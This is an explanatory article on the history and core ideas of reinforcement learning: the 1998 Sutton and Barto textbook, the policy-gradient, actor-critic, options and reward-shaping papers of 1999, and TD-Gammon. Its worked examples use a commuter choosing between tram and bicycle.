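# Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook and the delay before industry adopted its ideas

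## What is reinforcement learning, and where did the 1998 textbook come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Few people worked on it before Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, published by MIT Press in 1998, is the standard textbook. Much of the theory that engineers use today was in print by the end of 1999, but companies adopted the methods widely only in the 2010s and 2020s, mainly to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The usual explanations for the delay include weak neural networks, slow computers and a lack of data.

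### The basic terms

Suppose a woman has moved to a new city and wants to learn the quickest way to work. In reinforcement learning, she is called the agent, and everything she has to deal with (streets, trams, weather) is the environment. At any moment she is in some state, such as "at home" or "at the tram stop", and she picks an action, such as cycling or waiting for the tram. Her action leads to a new state and a reward, which is a number. Here the reward is minus the time each step takes, so a shorter trip earns a higher total.

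Say that cycling takes 25 minutes. The tram stop is 5 minutes away on foot. On four days out of five the tram runs and she is at work 12 minutes later, and on the fifth day the operator cancels it and she has to walk for 40 minutes. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come: −25 by bicycle, −17 on a good tram day and −45 on a bad one. In problems that go on for a long time, later rewards usually count for less. The learner multiplies each one by a further power of a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1:

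return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, the third reward counts for 81% of its face value. For a trip to work γ can simply be 1.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, for instance "always go to the tram stop". A value function gives the return she can expect from each state if she follows that policy. Under the tram policy, the value of being at home is −(5 + 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 40), or −22.6. The tram therefore beats the bicycle by 2.4 minutes on average, although it has a 20% chance of taking 45 minutes. A good choice depends on values rather than immediate rewards, because a state that brings a poor reward now can still be worth reaching for what usually follows it. Values are harder to obtain than rewards because the agent has to estimate them from experience. Sutton and Barto thought the central role of this estimation was arguably the most important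 thing the field had learned in decades.

The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states and the rewards together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a decision problem. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the woman knew all the travel times and the cancellation rate, she could calculate the best policy without making a single trip, using methods mathematicians had known since the 1950s. When the Association for Computing Machinery gave Barto and Sutton its Turing Award, it explained that the classical theory assumes the agent has this knowledge, while reinforcement learning lets both the environment and the rewards be unknown at the start (ACM, 2025).

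Sutton and Barto defined reinforcement learning by this problem rather than by any technique. Any method that suits the problem counts, so the definition covers methods that have little in common.

### Learning from a score

Most machine learning, in 1998 and since, has been supervised learning, in which a program trains on examples labeled with the right answer. Philip Thomas, who co-directs the Amherst laboratory Barto once ran, gives handwriting as the classic case in UMass Amherst's *Positive Reinforcement* (2025). People know which symbols are an A, so they can push the computer's output toward the correct label. Thomas's group works on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, where nobody has to supply the correct dose because the program learns from how good the outcome was, such as how close the patient's blood glucose came to its target.

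A correct answer is the same whatever the learner did, but a score depends entirely on the learner's action and does not show whether another action would have scored better. *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019) compares the source of the reward to a film critic, who can dislike a film without a concrete idea of what it should have been. The critic need not even know what the learner did. For example, someone can judge an arm movement clumsy without knowing anything about the nerve signals that produced it.

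Reinforcement learning can therefore be used where nobody can supply correct answers. In 1964 Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, but they relied on a teacher who could already do it. Four years later Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers set their program the same task without a teacher. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track.

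The drawback is that the learner has to explore. If the newcomer's first tram is cancelled and her trip takes 45 minutes, she goes back to her bicycle and may never find out that the tram is faster. Sutton and Barto measured this effect on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each a repeated choice among ten options with uncertain payoffs. A learner that always took the option it currently rated best earned about 1 per try, when about 1.55 was possible, because it often got stuck on an inferior option. Learners that occasionally tried a random option did better in the long run. In supervised learning, as researchers usually define it, the learner does not have to decide how much to explore.

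### An old idea that researchers dropped

Alan Turing described such a learner in a 1948 report. When his machine reached a situation for which it had no settled action, it would choose one at random and record the choice provisionally. A "pain" signal would cancel all the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal would make them permanent. Turing had no computer to run the design on. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated on a digital computer a small neural network that learned from reward, and the same year Marvin Minsky described an analog machine that also learned from reward in his doctoral thesis. Barto writes in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, that as far as he knows Farley and Clark's program was the first machine learning of any sort on a digital computer.

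Machine learning on digital computers began with reinforcement learning, but researchers then largely abandoned it for about 25 years. Barto's explanation is that many of them thought they were still doing it. A program that learns from labelled examples also makes attempts and "errors", but its error is the gap between its output and a known correct output. Trial and error in the psychologist's sense involves no known answer, and Barto would now prefer to call it "trial-and-evaluation".

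His evidence comes from the old papers. Farley and Clark ended their 1954 paper by hoping for systems that could classify and generalise, and their next paper was entirely about recognising patterns, which does not require rewards. In 1960 Widrow and Marcian Hoff compared their learning rule to a boss who looks for a better worker "by trial and error experimentation", although the rule corrected errors against known answers. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early neural network, also described his system in terms of reward and punishment, although it learned from labelled examples.

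The quotations support Barto's account of the early 1960s, but confusion cannot fully explain the years after that. In 1973 Widrow and two colleagues built a program that learned blackjack from its wins and losses. They called this "learning with a critic", as opposed to learning with a teacher. Widrow clearly understood the difference by then, but he still went back to supervised learning. Barto mentions a second cause, that most of the field turned to symbolic AI and away from learning of any kind, and regarded trial and error as a typical "weak method". By the 1970s, expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, were in fashion.

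A few people carried on regardless. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned by playing against itself. John Andreae built a trial-and-error learner called STeLLA, which few people heard of. Michie made a tic-tac-toe player out of matchboxes, one for every position, each containing coloured beads for the possible moves. He chose each move by drawing a bead at random, and after the game he added beads to the boxes he had used or took some away, depending on the result.

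### Klopf's neurons and the Amherst project

Harry Klopf, a scientist who worked for the US Air Force, did the most to revive the subject. Physiologists commonly held that living things seek homeostasis, a steady state in which variables such as temperature and blood sugar stay within narrow limits. *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (Klopf, 1972) instead proposed a "heterostatic" theory, in which the overriding goal is to maximize certain variables tied to pleasure. Klopf proposed that even a single neuron is a hedonist that treats excitatory inputs as rewards and inhibitory ones as punishments, and changes its connections to get more rewards. This applied to single cells the "law of effect" that the psychologist Edward Thorndike had stated for whole animals in 1911. Under that law, responses followed by satisfaction become more likely in the same situation, and those followed by discomfort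 become less likely.

Klopf thought that machine learning had narrowed to pattern recognition, and he got the Air Force to fund a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to find out whether his theory had merit. In 1977 the project hired Barto, who had just earned a doctorate in computer science, and Sutton joined a year later. As a psychology student at Stanford, Sutton had read what the library held on learning machines and found mostly pattern recognition. He knew that animals "do things to get rewards", as he put it in Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work*, and Klopf was the only author he found who wrote about reward. Sutton wrote to him, they had lunch, and Klopf suggested Amherst.

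Sutton and Barto had unusual freedom. For about five years they owed their sponsors only reports, and the professors in charge mostly left them alone. They compared Klopf's ideas with earlier work on learning in psychology and AI, and found that parts of his theory did not hold up. In late 1979 they kept perhaps its simplest idea, a learning system that wants something and changes its behaviour to get more of it. They had assumed, as others did, that the pioneers of the 1950s had already explored this idea thoroughly, but found that those researchers had barely begun.

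In the 1980s Barto, Sutton and their students turned the idea into working algorithms and linked it to the established mathematics of optimal control. Barto says they wanted to "speak the language" of the engineers and mathematicians in that field, partly hoping some would join in. By 1989 the two lines of work had fully merged. Barto and Sutton then spent about five years on a textbook, which they dedicated to Klopf's memory.

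### The book and its first readers

Sutton and Barto wanted to write a clear and simple account that people from any of the neighbouring disciplines could follow. They wrote from the perspective of AI and engineering, left most of the psychology and neuroscience to others, and did not use the usual theorem-and-proof format. Readers needed only elementary probability. Sutton and Barto intended the book to fill a one-semester course. It states the problem, presents three basic families of methods, and then covers ways of combining them and six case studies.

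Sutton and Barto noted that the field had hundreds of active researchers and "impressive applications", but wrote that the overall problem was "still far from being solved". Thomas Dietterich, who edited the book's series, was more optimistic in his 1998 foreword. He wrote that reinforcement learning promised to be "an extremely important new technology with immense practical impact".

Journals for several professions reviewed the book. The robotics journal *Robotica* published a review by Andrew (1999), titled *Reinforcement Learning*, in March. The *Knowledge Engineering Review* published *Reinforcement learning by AG Barto and RS Sutton* by Miroslav Kubat (1999), who taught machine learning in Louisiana and was already using the book in his seminar. He praised its "exceptional care and lucidity" and thought the case studies showed convincingly what the methods could do in realistic settings.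 He cared about the subject because the world does not come in neat sets of labelled examples. He blamed this for the disappointing record of machine learning, which despite many successes "never turned into major industry". His only comment on the future was that the book showed one direction it might take.

As Kubat saw it in 1999, machine learning as a whole had yet to become a big business, so reinforcement learning was not lagging behind a thriving supervised learning industry.

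On March 5, 2025, more than a quarter of a century after the textbook appeared, ACM announced that Barto and Sutton had won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for laying the "conceptual and algorithmic foundations" of the field. By then other works had cited the textbook more than 75,000 times. ACM said the algorithms were decades old, but the major advances in applications had come in the past fifteen years, from merging reinforcement learning with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Its leading examples were AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, and ChatGPT.

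Charles Anderson, a student in the Amherst group, combined reinforcement learning with multilayer neural networks in his 1986 dissertation, and Barto regards that work as the ancestor of today's deep reinforcement learning. ACM also lists the use of neural networks among the things that Barto and Sutton helped to develop. The combination was therefore twelve years old when the textbook came out, which is a problem for the most common explanation of the delay, that reinforcement learning became useful to industry once it was combined with neural networks. If that explanation is right, something must have made the combination work far better after 2010 than it had before.

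## What did the textbook teach, and what did the papers of 1999 add?

The best-known learning algorithms in the 1998 textbook were between nine and fifteen years old when it came out. Sutton and Barto showed how these algorithms fit together and how they relate to the older mathematics of control. They also held that value functions are "essential for efficient search in the space of policies", so nearly all the book's methods estimate values and derive the policy from them. A year later, Sutton and three colleagues at AT&T's research laboratory published a theorem about adjusting the policy directly, and methods of that kind now train large language models.

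### Part I: choosing and valuing

Sutton and Barto started with a problem that has only one situation, a slot machine with several levers, each of which pays a random amount around its own unknown average. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slang name "one-armed bandit". The learner keeps an estimate for each lever and corrects it after every pull:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (target − old estimate)

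Here the target is the latest payout. If the step size is 1 on a lever's first pull, 1/2 on its second, 1/3 on its third and so on, the estimate is the average of all payouts so far. If the step size stays at a constant value such as 0.1, recent payouts count for more, which suits a machine whose payouts change over time. This update rule recurs throughout the book, and most of the later algorithms differ mainly in the target they use.

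In Sutton and Barto's test with ten options, the learner that never explored found the best one in only about a third of the problems. The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy method, which picks at random on a small fraction of tries. With a fraction of 10%, the learner usually found the best option early but could choose it at most 91% of the time (90% deliberately and 1% by chance). With a fraction of 1%, it improved more slowly but eventually did better.

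A random choice is as likely to be the worst option as the second best. A softmax rule avoids this by making the probability of each option proportional to e raised to the power of its estimated value, so that options with higher estimates come up more often. Another method is to start every estimate at +5 when the true averages lie near 0. Each option the learner tries then returns less than estimated, so the learner moves on to the others until it has tried them all. Sutton and Barto considered these simple methods the state of the art but "far from a fully satisfactory solution". More refined methods existed, but they were too complex for the full reinforcement learning problem or relied on assumptions that seldom hold.

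Suppose the machine's display changes colour whenever its payouts change. The learner can then try to learn the best lever for each colour. Sutton and Barto called this associative search, and most people now call it a contextual bandit. In the full reinforcement learning problem, an action also affects which situation comes next.

The main tool for the full problem is an equation that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. In words, a state is worth the reward the agent expects on the next step plus the discounted value of the state it expects to be in afterwards. In symbols:

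V(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of state s, and π(s,a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in that state. The expected reward is r(s,a), and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. The sums run over all actions and all possible next states. For the newcomer on her way to work, the tram stop is worth −(0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 40), or −17.6. Under the tram policy, being at home is therefore worth −5 − 17.6 = −22.6, the same value as the average over whole trips.

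For the best possible policy, the average over actions becomes a maximum:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

At home this gives −22.6 (tram), which is larger than −25 (bicycle). An agent that has V* and can predict the result of each action only needs to look one step ahead, because V* already includes the rewards expected after that step.

Each state has one such equation, so in principle a computer can solve them all together. Sutton and Barto listed three conditions for this: exact knowledge of the probabilities and rewards, enough computing power, and states that satisfy the Markov property. They thought these conditions rarely held in practice. In backgammon, for example, the probabilities and rewards follow from the rules and the board shows the full state, but there are far too many positions for a computer to solve all the equations. Problems in which part of the state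 is hidden are harder still, and the book hardly covers them.

### Part II: three ways to find the values

Dynamic programming starts with arbitrary values and sweeps through all the states repeatedly, replacing each value with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, until the values stop changing. Say that home and the tram stop both start at 0. The first sweep gives the stop its correct value of −17.6, but home gets −5, because that sweep used the stop's old value of 0. The second sweep gives home −22.6, and a third changes nothing. The method requires knowing the cancellation rate, and the work grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, which Bellman called "the curse of dimensionality".

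Monte Carlo methods do not need this knowledge. The agent makes complete trips and averages the returns that followed each state. Because each update uses the actual return, the agent cannot update its estimates until the trip is over.

Temporal-difference learning also works without a model, and it updates after every step. The target is the reward just received plus the agent's current estimate for the next state:

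V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The arrow means "becomes", α is the step size, and the quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Sutton and Barto introduced the method with a tic-tac-toe player that keeps a table of its estimated chance of winning from every position. Positions with three Xs in a row count as 1, lost or drawn positions count as 0, and all others start at 0.5. The player usually moves to the position with the highest value. Suppose a position valued at 0.5 leads to one valued at 0.8. There is no reward yet and no discounting, so with a step size of 0.1 the player can update the first position's value before the game ends, to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.8 − 0.5), or 0.53.

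This player needs no information about its opponent, yet learns to exploit the opponent's mistakes. Dynamic programming would require the probability of every reply. The classic minimax strategy assumes a perfect opponent, so it avoids any position from which it could lose, even if it would always win from there against this particular opponent. Evolutionary methods try whole strategies and keep the ones that win most. They ignore what happens during the games, so when a strategy wins, all its moves get credit, even those it never played. Sutton and Barto thought this wasteful and left such methods out of the book.

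A cancelled tram shows how the three approaches differ. Suppose the newcomer's estimates are correct, −22.6 for home and −17.6 for the stop, and her step size is 0.1. She walks to the stop, finds the tram cancelled and arrives after 45 minutes.

| Method | What it needs | When it updates | Value of home after the cancelled tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | All probabilities and rewards | In sweeps over all states, without any trips | Still −22.6, since the calculation already includes cancellations |
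| Monte Carlo | Complete trips | At the end of each trip | −24.84 |
| Temporal-difference learning | Single steps | After each step | Still −22.6 that day, then −22.82 after the next walk to the stop |

With temporal-difference learning, the estimate for home does not change that day, because the walk to the stop went exactly as predicted. The estimate for the stop falls to −19.84, and the estimate for home falls a little on the next trip. A bad trip takes longer to affect the estimate for home than with Monte Carlo, but that estimate varies less with the luck of a single day.

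State values alone do not tell an agent what to do, because it still has to predict where each action leads. Chris Watkins solved this problem in 1989 with Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s,a) for each action in each state:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

When it isn't exploring, the agent picks the action with the highest Q. The maximum in the formula is the value of the best next action, even if the agent is about to explore by taking a different one. The agent can therefore learn about the best policy while following another, which is called off-policy learning. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so its values reflect the effects of exploratory mistakes. According to Sutton and Barto, Q-learning fully joined temporal-difference learning to the mathematics of optimal control.

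Barto, Sutton and Anderson had already published an actor-critic method in 1983 and tested it on Michie and Chambers's pole-balancing task. The actor is the policy and the critic is a value function. A positive temporal-difference error means the result was better than the critic predicted, so the actor becomes more likely to choose that action again. A negative error makes the action less likely.

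The temporal-difference idea goes back to Samuel's checkers program of 1959. Ian Witten published the simplest temporal-difference rule in 1977, but Barto and Sutton discovered his paper only in 1981, while finishing their actor-critic work. In 1988 Sutton separated the idea from the choice of actions, presented it as a general way of making predictions, and proved some of its convergence properties.

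### Part III: traces, features and models

The 1988 paper also introduced TD(λ). The agent keeps a fading record, called the eligibility trace, of the states it has just visited. Each new error changes the value estimates of all these states, but the older ones change less because their traces shrink by a factor of γλ at every step. On the day of the cancelled tram, the error at the stop is −22.4. If λ is 0.5, the estimate for home immediately drops by 0.1 × 0.5 × 22.4, or 1.12, to −23.72. A λ of 0 gives ordinary temporal-difference learning, a λ of 1 gives the Monte Carlo result, and values in between combine the two.

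A table with one entry per state is impossible for large problems, and it also prevents the agent from using what it learned in one state in a similar one. The book therefore has a chapter on function approximation. Most of the methods it teaches are linear, which means that the value is a weighted sum of features φ of the state:

V(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

After each step, every weight w changes by α times the error times its own feature.

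In tile coding, the designer lays several grids over the range of possible states, each shifted slightly against the others. For a moving cart, the two axes could be position and speed. Every state falls into one tile of each grid. Each tile is a feature that equals 1 if the state falls in it and 0 otherwise, so with ten grids a state's estimated value is the sum of ten weights. Nearby states share most of their tiles, so updating the value of one also changes the values of the others. The method is fast and easy to analyse, but a person has to choose the variables and the grids, and the number of tiles grows quickly with the number of variables.

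Sutton and Barto also covered neural networks, but called them "not the only, or necessarily the best, way" to generalize. Learning with any of these formulas can become unstable in ways that a table prevents.

They also covered planning, which they described as a fairly recent addition to reinforcement learning. In the Dyna design, the agent uses each real step both to update its values and to record what happened in a model of the environment. Between real steps, it picks states and actions it has tried before, looks up what followed, and applies the same learning rule to these imagined steps. After the cancelled tram, for instance, the newcomer could replay her walk to the stop in her head and lower the value of home without another trip. A refinement called prioritized sweeping starts with the states whose values are likely to change most. These methods depend on the model being right,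 and the book has a section on what happens when it is wrong.

### Adjusting the policy directly

If a policy always picks the action with the highest estimated value, a tiny change in one estimate can switch it to a different action. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, noted that such jumps were a key obstacle to proving that value-based methods converge. They added that these methods are designed to find a policy without randomness, although the best policy often has to be random, as in a game that rewards bluffing. Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, noted that updating the approximate values can also make the policy worse, even when the formula used to approximate them can represent values that would produce the best policy.

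A policy gradient method gives the policy its own adjustable numbers, θ. These could be the weights of a neural network that takes in a state and puts out a probability for each action. The method shifts θ in the direction that raises the policy's performance, ρ:

change in θ = α × ∂ρ/∂θ

A small change in θ causes only a small change in behaviour. The gradient ∂ρ/∂θ is hard to find without a formula for the environment. One could nudge each number in θ in turn and measure the effect, but a policy with a thousand numbers would need at least a thousand extra simulations.

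As Baxter and Bartlett recount, researchers found a shortcut in the 1960s. Suppose outcome x has probability q(x) and brings reward r(x). The expected reward is Σ r(x)q(x), and its gradient is Σ r(x)∇q(x), where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to θ. Dividing and multiplying each term by q(x) turns this into

Σ q(x) × r(x)∇q(x)/q(x)

which is the average of r(x)∇q(x)/q(x) over the outcomes that actually occur. A single simulation therefore supplies estimates for all the numbers in θ together.

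Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm, which he published in its best-known form in 1992, applies the shortcut to sequences of actions. After an episode, the agent makes this change for every action it took:

change in θ = α × return × ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a)

The division by π(s,a) corrects for the fact that the agent tries its favourite actions more often.

For example, an agent might have two actions, A and B, and a preference number for each. A softmax rule turns the preferences into probabilities. Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The agent picks A and gets a reward of 1. Under softmax, ∇π/π is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A's preference and −0.5 for B's. With a step size of 1, the update adds these values to the preferences, which become 0.5 and −0.5. The probability of A rises to e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73.

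This is a large change based on little evidence. B might also have given a reward of 1, in which case the agent would have become more likely to choose whichever action it tried. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from the return. If both actions always give a reward of 1 and the baseline is 1, the update is zero. A baseline does not change the average direction of the updates, but a good one makes them much less noisy.

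Sutton and colleagues wrote in 1999 that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with value functions and "has received relatively little attention". They wanted to speed it up with a learned value function, and they built on this formula:

∂ρ/∂θ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∂π(s,a)/∂θ × Q(s,a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s under its current policy, with later visits counting less if the task uses discounting. The term Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s under that policy. The formula is now called the policy gradient theorem.

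The theorem is useful because it does not require the derivative of d(s). A new policy changes both what the agent does in each state and which states it visits. The derivative of d(s) measures the effect on visits, which depends on the unknown environment.

The proof shows why the gradient has no term for the change in how often the agent reaches each state. The value of a state is the sum of π(s,a)Q(s,a) over the actions. A small change to θ shifts probability between actions, and it also changes the Q values because the agent will behave differently later. The rewards and transition probabilities belong to the environment and do not depend on θ, so the change in Q is the discounted change in the values of the next states. Each of those changes can be split in the same way. Repeating the split leaves only the shifts in probability at each state, weighted by how often the agent reaches that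 state under its current policy.

For example, let θ be the probability that the newcomer heads for the tram. The theorem gives −22.6 − (−25), or 2.4, so raising θ by 0.1 shortens her average trip by 0.24 minutes. She reaches the tram stop more often when θ is higher, but the −22.6 already includes what happens to her there.

The agent does not know Q either and has to estimate it. Sutton and colleagues proved that the gradient stays exact when a learned approximation replaces Q, provided that the approximation's features match the policy's in a specific way and that the agent has fitted it as well as it can. The remaining errors then cancel out. For a softmax policy, the matching approximation measures how much better an action is than the average in that state, which is called the advantage.

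Sutton and his coauthors then proved for the first time that a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, converges to a locally optimal policy with any differentiable function approximator. No small adjustment can improve such a policy, but a much better one may still exist elsewhere. The proof assumes that the agent fits the value approximation fully before each change to the policy, and that the step sizes shrink toward zero, but not too fast. The paper contains no experiments, and the theorem puts no limit on the number of trials the method may need.

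Parts of the theorem were older. Peter Marbach and John Tsitsiklis had discussed the formula in 1998 for tasks that run forever, drawing on work from 1995 and 1997. Sutton and colleagues acknowledged that Williams's theory could also be seen as implying the formula. They extended it to tasks with a fixed starting state, gave simpler proofs and added the convergence result.

### Actors and critics at two speeds

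Tsitsiklis and Vijay Konda, both at MIT, reached similar results independently and published them in the same conference proceedings. Their paper, *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, sorted most existing methods into two groups. Actor-only methods such as REINFORCE estimate the gradient again after each change of policy, without building on earlier estimates, and the result is often very noisy. Critic-only methods such as Q-learning may approximate the values well, but they don't reliably guarantee that the resulting policy is close to the best. An actor-critic method can reuse past experience through its critic and still improve the policy along a gradient.

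Their main observation was that the critic has less to learn than people had assumed. The actor usually has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states, and its gradient depends only on certain weighted sums of the Q values. The critic therefore needs to learn only the part of the value function that affects those sums, and the form of the policy determines which features the critic should use.

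In their algorithms, the actor and the critic both learn after every step. The actor's step size shrinks faster than the critic's, so in the long run the policy barely changes while the critic catches up. This is closer to how a real program runs than the proof by Sutton and colleagues, in which the critic finishes learning before the actor changes the policy.

Konda and Tsitsiklis showed that with a critic that uses λ = 1, the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, and that it converges to zero if the policy's parameters stay within bounds. The guarantee is weaker for λ below 1, but they expected those critics to work better in practice because their estimates are less noisy. The 1999 paper only outlines the proofs. Their later journal article, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, gives the full proofs and also covers continuous states and actions.

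### Options: actions that last many steps

In a standard Markov decision process, an agent chooses a new action at every time step, whereas a person deciding whether to visit a distant city doesn't think about each muscle movement. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proposed a small extension called the option, which represents a course of action that takes many steps. They had circulated a version as a technical report in April 1998, so the idea is about as old as the textbook.

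An option has three parts: the set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door could start wherever there is a door. Following its policy, the agent would reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the stopping rule would end the option once the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

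Existing methods therefore need little change. In Q-learning, the agent waits until the option stops after k steps and then updates

Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α [ R + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o) ]

where o is the option and R is the discounted reward collected along the way. A value can now jump back across k steps in a single update.

Mathematicians already had a theory of decisions that take varying amounts of time, but it treated each long action as indivisible. Sutton and colleagues examined the steps within these long actions, which they called options. They showed that an agent can do better than its plan by interrupting an option when something else has become more valuable. It can also learn about an option from fragments of its execution, or about several options from the same experience if the actions taken are consistent with all of them. It can improve an option by learning to reach a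 subgoal, though someone still had to choose the subgoal. By their own account, all these results had precursors, and their contribution was a simpler and more general setting.

### Which extra rewards are safe?

Engineers often add rewards for partial progress, because an agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a very long time before reaching it. This is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider and rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The rider rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point.

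Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with simple arithmetic. Every move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives -1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. By repeating this forever, it collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

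Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each step the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The rider then gains 3 for moving forward and loses 3 for moving back. A round trip still loses 2, as it did without shaping. The proof is short. Adding F lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, showing that any other extra reward based only on the step can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no other safe choice.

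The ideal potential is the optimal value function, but a rough guess also helps. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid where each step gave a reward of -1. Its moves went as intended 80% of the time and were random otherwise. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gave a crude estimate of the steps remaining, and the agent learned faster when the negative of that estimate was used as the potential.

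Wiewiora later showed, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that an agent that starts with the potentials as its initial Q values makes the same updates as one that gets the extra rewards, so safe shaping amounts to giving the agent a better first guess. Researchers still build on the 1999 result. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), for example, uses the agent's own current value estimate as the potential, so nobody has to design one by hand.

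### What changed in the second edition

The first edition has no chapter on policy gradients, but it has two short sections on actor-critic methods, one each in the chapters on temporal-difference learning and eligibility traces. The second edition, which Sutton and Barto began in 2012 and published in 2018, is about twice as long. Its Chapter 13 is entirely about policy gradient methods, including the 1999 theorem, REINFORCE with and without a baseline, and actor-critic methods. The final chapter has a section on options and another on designing reward signals.

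Other additions came from later research or a better understanding of old problems. They include Monte Carlo tree search, a section on neural networks and a chapter on off-policy learning with function approximation. In their preface, Sutton and Barto credited computing power with some of the progress since 1998, but wrote that new theory and algorithms had "been driving forces as well".

Even so, the core of the book stayed much the same. In both editions, Chapters 2 to 6 cover bandits, Markov decision processes, dynamic programming, Monte Carlo methods and temporal-difference learning in the same order, and Sutton and Barto call Chapter 6 the most important in both prefaces. By 2000, a reader of the first edition and the 1999 papers had the main ideas of those chapters and most of what Chapter 13 of the second edition would teach in 2018.

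## How close to practical use was reinforcement learning in 1998?

The last chapter of the textbook describes six learning programs and is a good record of what reinforcement learning could do at the time. A backgammon program played nearly as well as the world's best humans, and IBM was selling a version of it. Three others, for elevators, mobile phone channels and space shuttle cargo, did better than the kinds of methods engineers were using, but researchers had tested them only on simulated or invented problems. Sutton and Barto wrote that applications were "still far from routine" and typically took "as much art as science".

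### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 pieces each around a board of 24 points. A player who lands on a single enemy piece sends it back to the start. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each, so every move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400. In chess the multiplier is 30 to 40. Deep search, which works well in chess, was impractical in backgammon, so a program had to judge positions well.

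Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained Neurogammon, a neural network, on recorded expert games, and it won the backgammon title at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. He then tried to train a program without expert games. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) used backgammon to test whether temporal-difference methods could work on "complex real-world problems". In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) explained that he also wanted to compare these methods in detail with supervised learning. The comparison was unusually fair because the same person built both programs for the same game.

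TD-Gammon's network had 198 inputs. Of these, 192 described the pieces on the board's 24 points, with four inputs for white and four for black at each point. In each set of four, the first was 1 if the point held at least one piece, the second if it held at least two, and the third if it held at least three, while the fourth grew with any further pieces. The other six inputs gave the number of pieces each side had on the bar (where pieces wait after a hit), the number each side had already removed from the board, and whose turn it was. The inputs fed into a hidden layer of 40 units, each of which computed a weighted sum of them and squeezed it into the range from 0 to 1. The output, calculated from these 40 results in the same way, estimated the chance of winning. Tesauro added further outputs for wins that count double.

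After each move, the program compared its new estimate with the previous one and changed every weight w in the network:

change in w = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the estimate at move t, and the sum runs over all positions up to that move. ∇Yₖ measures how much a small change in w would alter the estimate for position k. Backpropagation, the standard method for training layered networks, calculates it efficiently. The rule is TD(λ) with a network instead of a table. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

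TD-Gammon played both sides, always choosing the move that led to the position it rated best. Its weights started out random, so it played badly at first, and games could last thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting the opponent's pieces and not leaving single pieces exposed. After about 300,000 games (Tesauro's article gives 200,000), it played about as well as Neurogammon, without having been given any information about good play.

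Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made inputs to the network, which encoded expert concepts such as the strength of a blockade. The resulting program, version 1.0, was clearly better than any earlier one. From version 2.0 on, the program also evaluated the opponent's possible replies to its most promising moves.

| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
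| 0.0 | 40 | 300,000 | Other programs | Level with the best |
| 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | Lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | Leading players at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon | Lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | Bill Robertie | Lost by 1 point over 40 games |

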